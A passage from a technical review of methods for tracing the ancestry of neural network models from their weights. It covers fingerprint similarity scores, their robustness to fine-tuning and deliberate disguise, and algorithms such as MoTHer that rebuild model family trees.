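### What rejecting independence leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show which model came first. If model B is a fine-tune of model A, the tests find a resemblance no matter which one the examiner calls model 1. Release dates may help, but a developer can release an older model after a newer one.

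A very small p-value doesn't show whether the connection between two models is direct. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, while Vicuna v1.5 and Orca 2 are both fine-tunes of Llama 2. The faster tests give p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, and siblings. Two models can fail the independence test because both started from a third, even if neither developer used the other's model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as do Zhang and Goldstein for MDIR. Finding out which model descends from the other requires other evidence from the weights.

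Two models might share their initial weights without sharing any training. Zhang and Goldstein count models with the same random seed as related, and in their experiment, the test detected this connection although the datasets differed. Developers who independently used the same architecture, initialisation code and default seed could produce such a pair. This is probably rare among large models, but because it is possible, correctly rejecting independence doesn't by itself prove that someone copied a trained model.

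## Which weight fingerprints survive further training and deliberate alteration?

A weight fingerprint can survive neuron shuffling, which invalidates the exact tests, if it measures something that shuffling doesn't change, such as a product of two matrices or the spread of the weights in a layer. But it then gives a similarity score instead of an exact p-value.

A good fingerprint stays similar after any change developers ordinarily make to a model, but differs between models with no common ancestor. These aims conflict because fewer changes can disturb a fingerprint that records less about a model, but such a fingerprint is also more likely to match an unrelated model's by chance.

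### Products in which the order cancels

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *HuRef* that once pre-training has settled, the direction of a model's weights barely changes during continued pre-training, fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. HuRef's first score is therefore the cosine between two models' weights. Its second score, for models whose parameters have been shuffled, compares attention and feed-forward quantities that shuffling does not change (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*).

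Multiplying matrices gives such quantities. The made-up block below has two neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one row of the incoming matrix and one column of the outgoing matrix.

```
            incoming    outgoing    outgoing × incoming
original    2  0        2  1        4  1
            0  1        0  2        0  2

swapped     0  1        1  2        4  1
            2  0        2  0        0  2
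```

Swapping the neurons changes both matrices but not their product. The first neuron contributes the 4 and the second contributes the 1 and the 2, and the product is the sum of these contributions, so their order doesn't matter. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the product unchanged.

A feed-forward product from a model 4,096 numbers wide has about 16.8 million entries, so unrelated models are very unlikely to match by chance. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) retested HuRef on 20 pairs of a base model and its fine-tune and on 27 pairs of models from different developers. Every fine-tuned pair scored at least 0.996. The unrelated pairs scored between -0.10 and 0.09, except for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which scored 0.385. The method compares models layer by layer, so Chen and colleagues could not use it on models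 of different depths.

*AWM* (2025) undoes deliberate alterations instead of relying on them to cancel out. According to Paper Notes' *AWM*, a third-party summary, the method first matches the positions in the two models' embeddings to find how someone reordered them or flipped their signs. It then compares the query and key matrices using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that rotations do not affect.

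The summary reports an AUC of 1.0 on 150 pairs of models. The AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 means every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The related models had gone through up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training, among other changes. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, AWM scored the 20 fine-tunes at 0.997 or higher and the 27 unrelated pairs below 0.01.

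### One number per matrix

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler fingerprint that reduces each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights. A model with 32 layers gives four sequences of 32 numbers, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices. The method correlates each sequence with the corresponding one from another model, stretching the shorter sequence to fit if the models differ in depth.

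Shuffling a matrix's entries doesn't change their standard deviation, and the method doesn't require models to have the same width. It can therefore compare a model with a descendant that has a different architecture. Yoon and colleagues tested it on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which its developer made by upcycling Qwen-1.8B. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several alternative feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. The two models' attention sequences remained strongly similar.

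Sequences this short can also match without any shared ancestry. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 5, 9 have a correlation of 0.96 just because both rise. If many models have weights that vary more in later layers, their sequences will correlate regardless of who trained them.

Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. But when Chen and colleagues ran a retest, 15 of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.7. Five scored above 0.927, the average Yoon and colleagues had used to claim publicly that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B.

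A threshold of 0.99 would have classified every pair in the retest correctly, because all the fine-tunes scored at least 0.997 and no other pair scored above 0.986. But it would reject any descendant whose score had fallen to 0.927 after long further training, and those are the cases Yoon and colleagues designed the method for.

Chen and colleagues propose a score called Trace. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, then correlate the resulting sequences as Yoon and colleagues do. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights. If the average weight is close to zero, this value is therefore roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the weights, and the two methods should give nearly the same correlations for the attention matrices. Trace also includes the three feed-forward matrices and averages all seven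 correlations.

The published scores are hard to reconcile with this. For Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Chen and colleagues report 0.928 with Yoon and colleagues' method and 0.170 with Trace. Both figures could be right only if the feed-forward sequences had an average correlation of about -0.84. A difference in how they implemented the two methods seems at least as likely, so their retest doesn't settle how often the older method gives false positives. (This is a calculation from the published scores, and Chen and colleagues don't make it.)

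Trace scored every fine-tune at 0.997 or higher and every other pair at 0.930 or lower. The paper's total of more than 110 pairs consists of 57 pairs of released models and a second version of each pair with slight random noise added. The noise didn't change the fine-tunes' scores, but it lowered the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029 and the score for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B from 0.868 to 0.426. Yoon and colleagues' score for these pairs stayed the same to four decimal places, which is another reason to suspect a problem with the implementation.

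Trace is mainly for recognising models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a design and a training process but differ in size. It separated ten such pairs from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.655 for Yoon and colleagues' method and 0.256 for AWM. But models can share a training process without sharing ancestry, so AWM's low scores are correct if the developer trained each size from its own random start. AWM gave one same-series pair, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B, a high score of 0.67, though, which suggests that Mixtral may have inherited weights from Mistral-7B.

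### How evenly a matrix spreads its strength

The singular values of a matrix stay the same when someone reorders or rotates its rows or columns, so they are a natural basis for a fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* describes two earlier methods of this kind, SELF and GhostSpec, that use attention weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gate matrix of each feed-forward block, and its features are called GATE.

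For each gate matrix, the method keeps the largest singular values (128 in the main tests), divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates:

f = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

The result, f, is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal shares give f = 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The method then divides the model's layers into eight groups by depth and averages f within each group. These eight averages are the fingerprint, and the similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

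GATE scores between models and their bases were high even after long further pre-training, at 0.973 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.986 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although Wang found much lower plain cosine similarities for such models. In the first test, which covered 29 pairs, no unrelated pair scored above 0.229.

The results were less clear-cut in a larger test of 120 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, GATE detected 90% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). The threshold is an empirical choice, not a guarantee, according to He and colleagues.

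The results also depend on how many groups the layers are divided into. With 16 groups instead of eight, the lowest score among the pruned, quantised and otherwise altered models in the first test fell from 0.911 to 0.032. He and colleagues chose eight after comparing the options on those same 29 pairs, so scores on new models may be somewhat lower.

Chen and colleagues use singular vectors, the directions that go with the singular values, to compare models already known to share a base. Their subspace alignment score measures how closely the 256 strongest directions of each matrix stay aligned after training, with 1 meaning they haven't turned at all. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a set of example answers gave a score of 0.976, and using the full set gave 0.889. The official Thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184.

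Storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights in 4 bits lowered the alignment score to 0.357 without any training, so a low score isn't always a sign of heavy training. Chen and colleagues report no alignment scores for unrelated models, so the score can't show whether two models are related.

### A signature that unrelated models share

*Training Leaves Traces* uses the product of a block's outgoing and incoming matrices, but first removes a part that all trained models share. Language models are built from residual blocks, which add their output to their input. After training, the diagonal entries of a block's product sum to an unusually large value, usually negative, relative to the overall size of the matrix.

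This pattern is regular enough to show which matrices belong together. The researchers set aside the known pairings between the incoming and outgoing matrices of a model's blocks, then looked for the pairing with the strongest diagonals. They recovered every pair in GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In models with random weights, the same procedure found at most 4% of the pairs.

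The pattern also depends on the residual connection. A small network with one reached 100% after training, while a similar network without one stayed at about 3%. The researchers suggest that a residual block's two matrices receive coordinated updates that build up along the diagonal, because the block only has to learn a correction to its input. They call this explanation plausible but unproven.

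Every trained model with residual blocks can be expected to show this signature, so it can't reveal ancestry. When the researchers tried it as a lineage test, the AUC was 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. They therefore split each product M into a common part and a remainder E:

M = (t / d) × I + E

Here t is the total of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the model, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the product in the earlier example, t is 6 and d is 2:

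```
4  1     3  0     1   1
0  2  =  0  3  +  0  -1
```

The method discards the first part and treats the remainder as one long list. It calculates the cosine between the lists for every pair of blocks, one from each model, giving less weight to blocks whose diagonal pattern is weak. It then matches the blocks to get the highest total and averages the matched cosines. A model scores 1 against itself, and independent models score close to 0.

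In tests on small GPT-2 models, removing the common part lowered the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The unadjusted products had already separated every related pair from every unrelated one, so the adjustment did not classify any more pairs correctly. It might help more with distant descendants, whose scores are lower.

### Building a reference null

*Training Leaves Traces* sets its threshold by scoring the reference model against models of the same depth and width that other developers trained independently. A suspect model counts as related only if it scores higher than all of them.

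The comparison covered seven independent models with the same shape as Llama 2 7B, including Amber, Yi-6B and two versions each of OpenLLaMA and Baichuan. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. The paper's text says the seven independent models all scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, although its table gives 0.0004 for the first version of OpenLLaMA. Code Llama's score is far above both figures.

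Even so, the number of comparisons limits the p-value, as it does in the permutation test. With seven independent models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 0.125. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 independent models of the same shape, and adding fine-tunes of the existing seven wouldn't help because they aren't independent of one another. Shuffled copies can't serve as extra comparisons here, because they would all get the same score as the original.

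A rough calculation is more informative than the p-value. The cosine between two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices is typically about 0.0002, and averaging over 32 blocks reduces this to about 0.00004. Six of the seven independent models scored at or near this level, as expected if their remainders are unrelated. This supports the conclusion about Code Llama if the remainders of unrelated models behave like random matrices, but seven models are only weak evidence that they do.

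### Results by type of change

The scores in this table are on different scales and come from different sets of models, so a higher number doesn't mean a better method. "Spread" is Yoon and colleagues' method, and "Centred" is the one from *Training Leaves Traces*. "Retest" means Chen and colleagues or He and colleagues tested someone else's method, and a dash means no comparable figure exists.

| | HuRef | AWM | Spread | Trace | GATE | Centred |
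|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 47 (retest) | 150 | 66, from 12 models | 57, each also with noise | 29, then 120 | 45 with small GPT-2s, 10 with Llama 2 |
| Threshold | – | – | No set value | No set value | 0.9 | Highest score of an independent model |
| Detection and false positives | AUC 1.0 (retest) | AUC 1.0 | AUC 1.0 (retest) | AUC 1.0 | 90% and 4.44% | AUC 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.996 or more (retest) | 0.997 or more (retest) | 0.997 or more (retest) | 0.997 or more | 0.996 or more | 0.980 or more |
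| Continued pre-training | Stable, by its own account | AUC 1.0, up to 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.927 in an alleged case | Not tested | 0.973 (code), 0.986 (mathematics) | 0.336 (Code Llama) |
| Pruning | AUC 1.0 (retest) | AUC 1.0 | – | 1.000 with 10–30% removed | 1.000 with 50% removed | 0.855 or more with 30–70% removed |
| Quantisation | AUC 1.0 (retest) | – | – | 1.000 at 8 and 4 bits | 0.911 at 8 bits, 0.926 at 4 | 0.999 at 8 and 6 bits |
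| Merging of models | – | – | – | 1.000 for two siblings | Not tested | Follows the share inherited, in toy networks |
| Changed architecture | Needs equal depth unless adapted | AUC 1.0, including upcycling | Strong similarity after upcycling | Not tested | 0.920 with 6 of 32 layers removed | Needs equal depth and width |

(Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning here mostly means setting some weights to zero.)

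All six methods recognise models after ordinary fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights. Continued pre-training is a harder test, and there is less evidence on it. Trace perfectly separated related from unrelated models, but its test set included no descendants made by continued pre-training, so the result might not hold for a model like Code Llama.

There is little evidence on merging either. Chen and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the parents already had nearly the same weights. *Training Leaves Traces* used parents with separate origins, but only in toy networks. In those networks, the score rose steadily with the share of weights or blocks that came from the reference model, which suggests a fingerprint could estimate how much of a model descends from another.

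### Deliberate alteration

All six fingerprints except HuRef's plain cosine should withstand a simple reordering of neurons. *Training Leaves Traces* tested this on fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and its score changed by less than one ten-millionth. Trace and GATE withstand it because they use singular values, which reordering doesn't change.

The methods differ more when a block's weights are rescaled, which changes singular values but cancels out in products. In the small networks of *Training Leaves Traces*, a plain comparison of singular values separated every related pair from every unrelated one after reordering, but after strong rescaling it ranked every unrelated pair as more similar than every related one. GATE has some protection because the function applied to the gate values is curved, so doubling a neuron's gate weights and halving another set would change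 the model's output.

Rotation, by contrast, leaves singular values unchanged, and AWM's use of CKA handles rotated query and key matrices. But rotating the numbers that pass between blocks destroys the centred score. *Training Leaves Traces* argues that this is not a practical threat, because the learned weights that rescale each block's input would stop a rotated model from working as before. But Zhu and colleagues' list of disguises includes both such rotations and replacing the rescaling weights, with compensating changes elsewhere. The centred score is therefore probably more vulnerable than *Training Leaves Traces* suggests, although nobody seems to have tested it on a model disguised in this way.

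An attacker who knows which fingerprint the examiner will use can also alter the quantity it measures, though this makes the model somewhat worse. He et al. tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Small changes aimed at GATE lowered the score to 0.652 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 12.4%. A gentler attempt lowered the score to 0.891, just under the threshold, and raised perplexity by 3.1%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the score, so a fingerprint's resistance to noise is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who knows it is being used.

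*Training Leaves Traces* ran a similar attack on toy networks. Lowering the score to the level of an independent model increased the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. The increase in error could be quite different for a large language model. An examiner who computes several unrelated fingerprints should be harder to fool than one who relies on a single score, because the attacker would have to alter every fingerprint without ruining the model.

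### Models trained only on another model's outputs

None of these fingerprints can be expected to link two models if one only learned from the other's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. A student that starts from its own random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights, however well it imitates the teacher.

The student learns what to compute from the teacher's outputs, but how its weights carry out that computation depends largely on its random initialization, as in any independent training run. Its matrix products and singular values therefore don't match the teacher's.

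*Training Leaves Traces* tested this with students of its small GPT-2 models. The students averaged a score of 0.002 against their teachers, compared with 0.003 for independent models. The test was mild because the students chose the same next token as their teachers 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. Closer imitation probably wouldn't change the result much, unless the student also copied the teacher's internal blocks, as in Zhu and colleagues' retraining experiment.

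A low score for such a student is correct if the question is whether it inherited weights. But a developer whose licence forbids training on its model's outputs can't use weight fingerprints to enforce that rule, and would need behavioural evidence. Methods such as REEF run the models and compare their internal activations, but unrelated models can look as similar as related ones on this measure.

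Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues both report that their fingerprints survive distillation, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as their example. Its developer started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained them further on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Trace gives it a score of 0.999 against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and GATE gives it 0.985 against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both scores correctly indicate that the model descends from the Qwen family, but neither paper tests whether its weights reveal anything about DeepSeek-R1, the model it learned to imitate.

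## How can a family tree be rebuilt from weights alone?

Independence tests and weight fingerprints can show that two models are related, but rebuilding a family tree also requires working out which models are directly connected and which one in each pair is the parent. Horwitz and colleagues, who defined the model tree, proposed a method called MoTHer (from "Model Tree Heritage") that needs no training data and doesn't run the models. It connects models whose weights are close together and infers which is the parent from how many unusually large weights each model has.

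### Grouping models and measuring distance

MoTHer first sorts the collection into families. It calculates the distance between the weights of every pair of models, then groups the models that are close together. This can work even if all the models have the same architecture, because unrelated models are usually much farther apart than related ones.

Within a family, the distance measure depends on how the developers fine-tuned the models. For full fine-tunes, MoTHer computes the Euclidean distance between corresponding weight matrices and averages it over the layers. For LoRA fine-tunes, it computes the rank of the difference between the matrices in each layer and uses the highest rank.

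Suppose a developer adds a rank-8 adapter to a base model, and someone else then adds a rank-16 adapter to the result. If the adapters are independent, the base and its child differ by a matrix of rank 8, the child and grandchild by one of rank 16, and the base and grandchild by one of rank 24. The two smallest ranks belong to the two real parent-child pairs. The ordinary distance between weights usually grows with each step too, because separate rounds of training tend to change the weights in unrelated directions. In a tree of 21 fully fine-tuned models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between this distance and the number of steps separating two models on the tree.

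Siblings can break this pattern. If two children have moved the same distance from their parent, they are closer to each other than to the parent whenever the cosine between their changes is above 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image model three times with identical settings but different random seeds, and the siblings were farther from each other than from their parent. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that siblings can be closer to each other when a developer trains many versions of a model with slightly different settings. Connecting nearest neighbours would then wrongly link siblings as parent and child.

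### Kurtosis as a sign of direction

The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so inferring direction requires a quantity that steadily rises or falls during training. MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. To calculate it, take each value's difference from the average, find the mean of the fourth powers of these differences, and divide by the square of their variance. Here are two lists of eight numbers:

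```
-1  -1  -1  -1   1   1   1   1      kurtosis 1
-2   0   0   0   0   0   0   2      kurtosis 4
```

Both lists have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The fourth powers average 1 in the first list and (16 + 16) / 8 = 4 in the second, where two outliers account for all the variation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of each layer's weights. Horwitz and colleagues found that this total rose almost steadily while image models trained on large, general datasets, and fell almost steadily when they trained further on narrow tasks. They call these stages generalisation and specialisation. In a family of specialised models, a parent should therefore have a higher total than its children.

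Their explanation is that a model needs a wider variety of weights, including more outliers, to handle general data than to handle a narrow task. They present this as an intuition and base their use of kurtosis on observation. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis changed consistently in all the models they trained.

### Combining distance and direction

MoTHer gives every possible arrow a cost and looks for the cheapest tree. The costs form a table:

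M = D + λ(K XOR T)

The entry in row i and column j is the cost of an arrow from model i to model j. D is the distance between the two models. K is 1 if model i has lower kurtosis than model j, and 0 otherwise. T is 1 for generalisation and 0 for specialisation. XOR is 1 when exactly one of K and T is 1, which adds λ to the entry when the arrow runs against the direction that kurtosis predicts. Horwitz and colleagues set λ to 0.3 times the average distance, and multipliers from just above 0 up to 5 gave almost the same results.

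A valid tree has one root and exactly one arrow into every other model. Picking the lowest-scoring arrow into each model doesn't guarantee a tree, because two models may each be the other's lowest-scoring parent. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm starts with these arrows, treats any loop as a single model, and finds the way to break it that adds the least to the total score. It repeats this until no loops remain.

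### A worked tree with three models

The following numbers are invented. Models A, B and C belong to one family, and all three are specialised. Their kurtosis values are 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1. The distance is 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4.5 between A and C. The distance table has nine entries, including a zero for each model's distance from itself, and they average 2.11. Multiplying this average by 0.3 gives λ = 0.63.

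| Arrow | Distance | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B to A | 2 | 0.63 | 2.63 |
| B to C | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| C to B | 3 | 0.63 | 3.63 |
| A to C | 4.5 | 0 | 4.50 |
| C to A | 4.5 | 0.63 | 5.13 |

The lowest-scoring arrow into A comes from B, the lowest into B comes from A, and the lowest into C comes from B. The arrows between A and B form a loop. Dropping the arrow from B to A makes A the root and leaves the chain A to B to C, with a total score of 5.0. Dropping the arrow from A to B instead makes B the parent of both A and C, for a total score of 5.63. The best tree rooted at C is the chain C to B to A, with a total score of 6.27 before rounding the penalties. MoTHer therefore returns A to B to C.

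A small change in kurtosis can alter this answer. If B had a kurtosis of 5.2, the penalty would apply to the arrow from A to B, and the tree rooted at B would have the lowest total, 5.0. The training stage label matters even more. If someone labelled all three models as generalised, every penalty would move to the opposite arrow, and MoTHer would return the chain in reverse, C to B to A.

All the arrows in a tree point away from the root, so once the connections are fixed, choosing the root determines the direction of every arrow. Ogawa and colleagues supplied the root in their experiments with small language-model trees. As a reference point, they also connected the models by weight distance alone, and this found every true connection. With the root known, that is enough to recover the whole tree. (Their own method, which doesn't read the weights, picked the right parent only 56% of the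 time when it had to use similar examples in place of the actual training examples.)

Those trees had only seven or nine models, nearly all made with LoRA and the same settings, so connecting the models may be harder in a real collection. Still, the result suggests that finding the root is often harder than connecting the models.

### How MoTHer performed

Horwitz and colleagues built a dataset of over 500 image models to test MoTHer. Each of its four main groups contains 105 models from five unrelated vision transformers (ViTs) on Hugging Face. Each ViT is the root of a tree with four children and 16 grandchildren, fine-tuned on various image tasks. A predicted arrow between two models counts as correct only if it connects the right pair in the right direction.

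| Group | Accuracy | Trees with errors |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ranks from 8 to 64 | 1.0 | None |
| LoRA, all rank 16 | 0.96 | One, at 0.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 | Two, at 0.85 each |
| Mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.83 or 0.9 | All five, at 0.9 each |

The paper gives two figures for the mixed group, 0.83 in its results table and 0.9 in the text. In the other groups, the overall figure is the average of the values for the five trees. That average would be 0.9 for the mixed group, so either the 0.83 or the values for the separate trees must be wrong.

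MoTHer sorted all the models into the right families. The errors in the full fine-tuning group came from kurtosis values in the wrong order. For the first LoRA group, accuracy was 1.0 using rank as the distance and 0.78 using ordinary distance. Rank doesn't work for a mixed family, because full fine-tuning isn't limited to low-rank changes.

MoTHer was only slightly less accurate on a larger tree. Horwitz and colleagues built a tree of 121 models from one of the ViTs, with five generations and three children for each parent. MoTHer got 79% of the arrows right, compared with 85% in the 21-model tree from the same root. It also rebuilt a 21-model tree of ResNets, an older type of image network, without errors.

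To test compressed models, the researchers fine-tuned another set of ViTs, on which MoTHer had an accuracy of 0.89. Setting the smallest 90% of the weights to zero lowered this to 0.85. With 99% set to zero, accuracy was still 0.68, compared with about 0.05 for guessing, so the few largest weights evidently carry enough information to place most of these models. Storing a random half of the models in 16 or 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

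Only one test used a model family that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. It covered versions 1.1 to 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developers had documented how the versions were related. MoTHer found three of the four parent-to-child links, but it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. A misleading distance caused the error, since kurtosis gave the expected direction.

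Each Stable Diffusion version was a better general-purpose model than the one before, so Horwitz and colleagues labelled the versions as generalised. The usual label for a fine-tune would have reversed the penalties, as in the three-model example.

### Assumptions about the collection

The user therefore has to supply the training stage, because the weights alone don't provide it. Horwitz and colleagues think this is reasonable because people generally know whether a model is a general foundation model or a specialised one. That may be harder to tell for a model like Qwen2.5-Coder, which had long further pre-training on code. This training was narrower than the original pre-training but much broader than ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't obvious whether kurtosis should rise or fall. Horwitz and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the stage automatically or find a sign of direction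 that doesn't depend on it.

The user also has to supply the number of families. If that number is too low, MoTHer puts unrelated families into one group, and the tree algorithm connects them because it always returns a single tree for each group. If the number is too high, MoTHer splits a real family. Tests of whether two models are related could help the user choose the number, at least when nobody has disguised the models.

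MoTHer can only choose parents from the collection. If a developer fine-tunes three models from a private base and publishes only the fine-tunes, MoTHer would make one of the siblings the root, and its output would look just like the output for a family with a public base. If an intermediate model is missing, MoTHer has to attach its children somewhere else. Ogawa and colleagues state that their method assumes no missing models. That assumption is unlikely to hold for every family in a public repository, because developers often keep intermediate versions to themselves.

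### Does kurtosis fall when people fine-tune language models?

Horwitz and colleagues tested kurtosis in most detail on ViTs. They fine-tuned one at nine learning rates, five times each. Kurtosis fell steadily in every run except those at the two highest rates, where training failed. It became noisy once a model had stopped improving. These results don't show whether the pattern holds for large language models, which are trained on different data and often go through several kinds of post-training.

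*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether kurtosis falls from base to descendant in 16 families of language models, with 16 bases and 160 descendants in total. It compared each descendant's kurtosis with its base's and predicted that the model with the higher value was the parent. This was right for 79.2% of the 130 models trained on example answers, so kurtosis usually falls in language models, but with many exceptions.

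The other 30 models had gone through reinforcement learning or related training on preferences. The prediction was right for 16 of them (53.3%), which is no better than tossing a coin. Some were trained with DPO, which many researchers don't count as reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show how kurtosis behaves under reinforcement learning alone.

One likely reason for the poor result is that preference training can change the weights very little. Suppose a matrix has a kurtosis of 5, and training adds normally distributed changes that are unrelated to the existing weights. Changes 15% as large as the weights, about the size that Shiromani measured for training on example answers, would lower the kurtosis to about 4.91. A DPO change of 0.1% would lower it by only 0.000004. If training happened to enlarge a few of the biggest weights even slightly, kurtosis would rise instead. (This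 is a rough calculation and doesn't come from any of these papers.)

MoTHer did much worse on whole trees, identifying the right root in only three of the 16 language-model families (18.8%). In a family where every model descends directly from the base, a single child with higher kurtosis than the base is enough to cause an error. Making that child the root reverses only its own arrow, which removes a penalty without adding any. The families have ten descendants on average, and the kurtosis comparison was right for 74.4% of all pairs. If the errors were independent, all ten comparisons would be right only about 5% of the time. The actual share of correct roots is higher, probably because the errors are concentrated in certain families.

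Li and colleagues took the family relationships from Hugging Face's records and model descriptions, which contain mistakes. But mislabelled models are unlikely to explain so many wrong roots, because two other methods found most or all of the recorded roots. Kurtosis therefore seems to be a weak guide to direction among language models, despite its success on ViTs.

### Direction from the size of the weights

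Another line of work began with an easier problem, in which it is already known which model is the child. *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) looks for that model's parent in a list of candidates. One of its methods adds an approximation of fine-tuning to a measure of how similar two networks are, and the other trains a detector on known examples. Unlike MoTHer, this approach needs the fine-tuning data and has to run the models.

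Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, removed the requirement to know which models were parents. They proposed using the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to determine which of two related models is the parent. In a simplified mathematical model of wide networks, they show that the norm grows during training, as long as training doesn't pull the weights too strongly towards zero. There is also a geometric reason to expect this. If the weights have a norm of 10 and training adds a change of norm 1 at right angles to them, the new norm is about 10.05.

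Choosing the model with the smaller norm as the parent was right for 95% to 97% of pairs in three Stable Diffusion families and 88.6% in the Llama 2 family, but only 58.0% in the Llama 3 family. Yu and Wang chose which weights to include using a small set of models with known relationships, so the rule relied partly on labelled models. When Li and colleagues tried the norm on their own collection, it was right for 76.9% of the language-model pairs and half of the image-generator pairs. Like MoTHer, it found only three of the 16 language-model roots.

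Yu and Wang also trained a detector to read pairs of weights and predict whether the models were related and which was the parent. It correctly identified the parent in about 92% of the Llama 2 pairs and 80% of the Llama 3 pairs. However, the same five parents appeared in the training and test data, paired with different children, so the detector could have learned to recognise those parents. That would be useful to a company looking for copies of its own model but wouldn't help with an unfamiliar family.

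Their test on unfamiliar architectures supports this concern. A detector trained and tested on small ViTs got 89% of the relationships right on one image dataset. A detector trained on much simpler networks got 62% on the same ViTs, while the best method that needed no training got 74%. Accuracy also fell as the number of generations between two models increased, from 88% for parent and child to 74% for models three generations apart.

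### Direction from a third model

Li and colleagues compare the two models with a third from the same family, which they call a witness, rather than reducing each model to a single number as kurtosis and the norm do. At each of the two models, they measure the angle between the directions to the other model and to the witness. The angle should be wide at a parent because its children have moved away in unrelated directions. It should be narrower at a child because the parent and the sibling lie in roughly the same direction from it.

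In a two-dimensional example, the parent is at (0, 0), one child is at (1, 0), and the witness, another child, is at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and the witness are (-1, 0) and (-1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is the predicted parent. In the real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 at the parents and 0.55 at the children.

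With one witness per decision, this gave the right direction for 95.3% of the language-model pairs. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the strongest directions of change in each matrix got every pair right when it used all the witnesses, and also identified all 16 roots. Li and colleagues obtained similar but less consistent results on small collections of image generators and models that take in both images and text.

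Angles and distances are closely linked, though Li and colleagues stress that their test uses angles and not just distances. In any triangle, the larger of two angles faces the longer side, so for a single matrix, the model with the wider angle, and thus the lower cosine, is always closer to the witness. Li and colleagues don't make this geometric argument. Their method differs from an ordinary distance comparison mainly because it averages the cosines over many matrices, which prevents a few matrices with very large changes from dominating the result. A simpler rule, which chooses the model with the smallest average distance to the rest of the family, found 13 of the 16 roots.

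The link to distance also means the test should fail when the witness is closer to the child than to the parent, as a descendant of the child usually is. In the three-model example, the true order is A to B to C, and C is closer to B than to A. With C as the witness, the cosine is 0.85 at A and -0.60 at B, so the test would wrongly make B the parent of A. The test works so well on these 16 families largely because most of their members branch directly from the base. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated it on complex trees.

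A separate rule orders the models in a chain, and it requires the base. The directions from a late model to the base and to the earlier models are all roughly the same, so the average cosine between these directions is higher for later models. This rule correctly ordered five chains of three successive fine-tunes.

The test can also fail when the witness has changed far more than the child. One small model in the collection had changed so little that some witnesses had moved over 40,000 times as far from the base. In other failures, the child and the witness had moved in almost the same direction. For three DPO models listed as children of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosines between their changes were 0.9999 or more. They may all have started from the same intermediate model, such as Qwen's own instruction-following version, and so share almost all of their change from the base. The test also failed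 on OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT. The records list both as children of the same base, but their names suggest that one is the other's parent. Some of these errors may come from incomplete records, but they also show how a hidden intermediate model could make the test fail.

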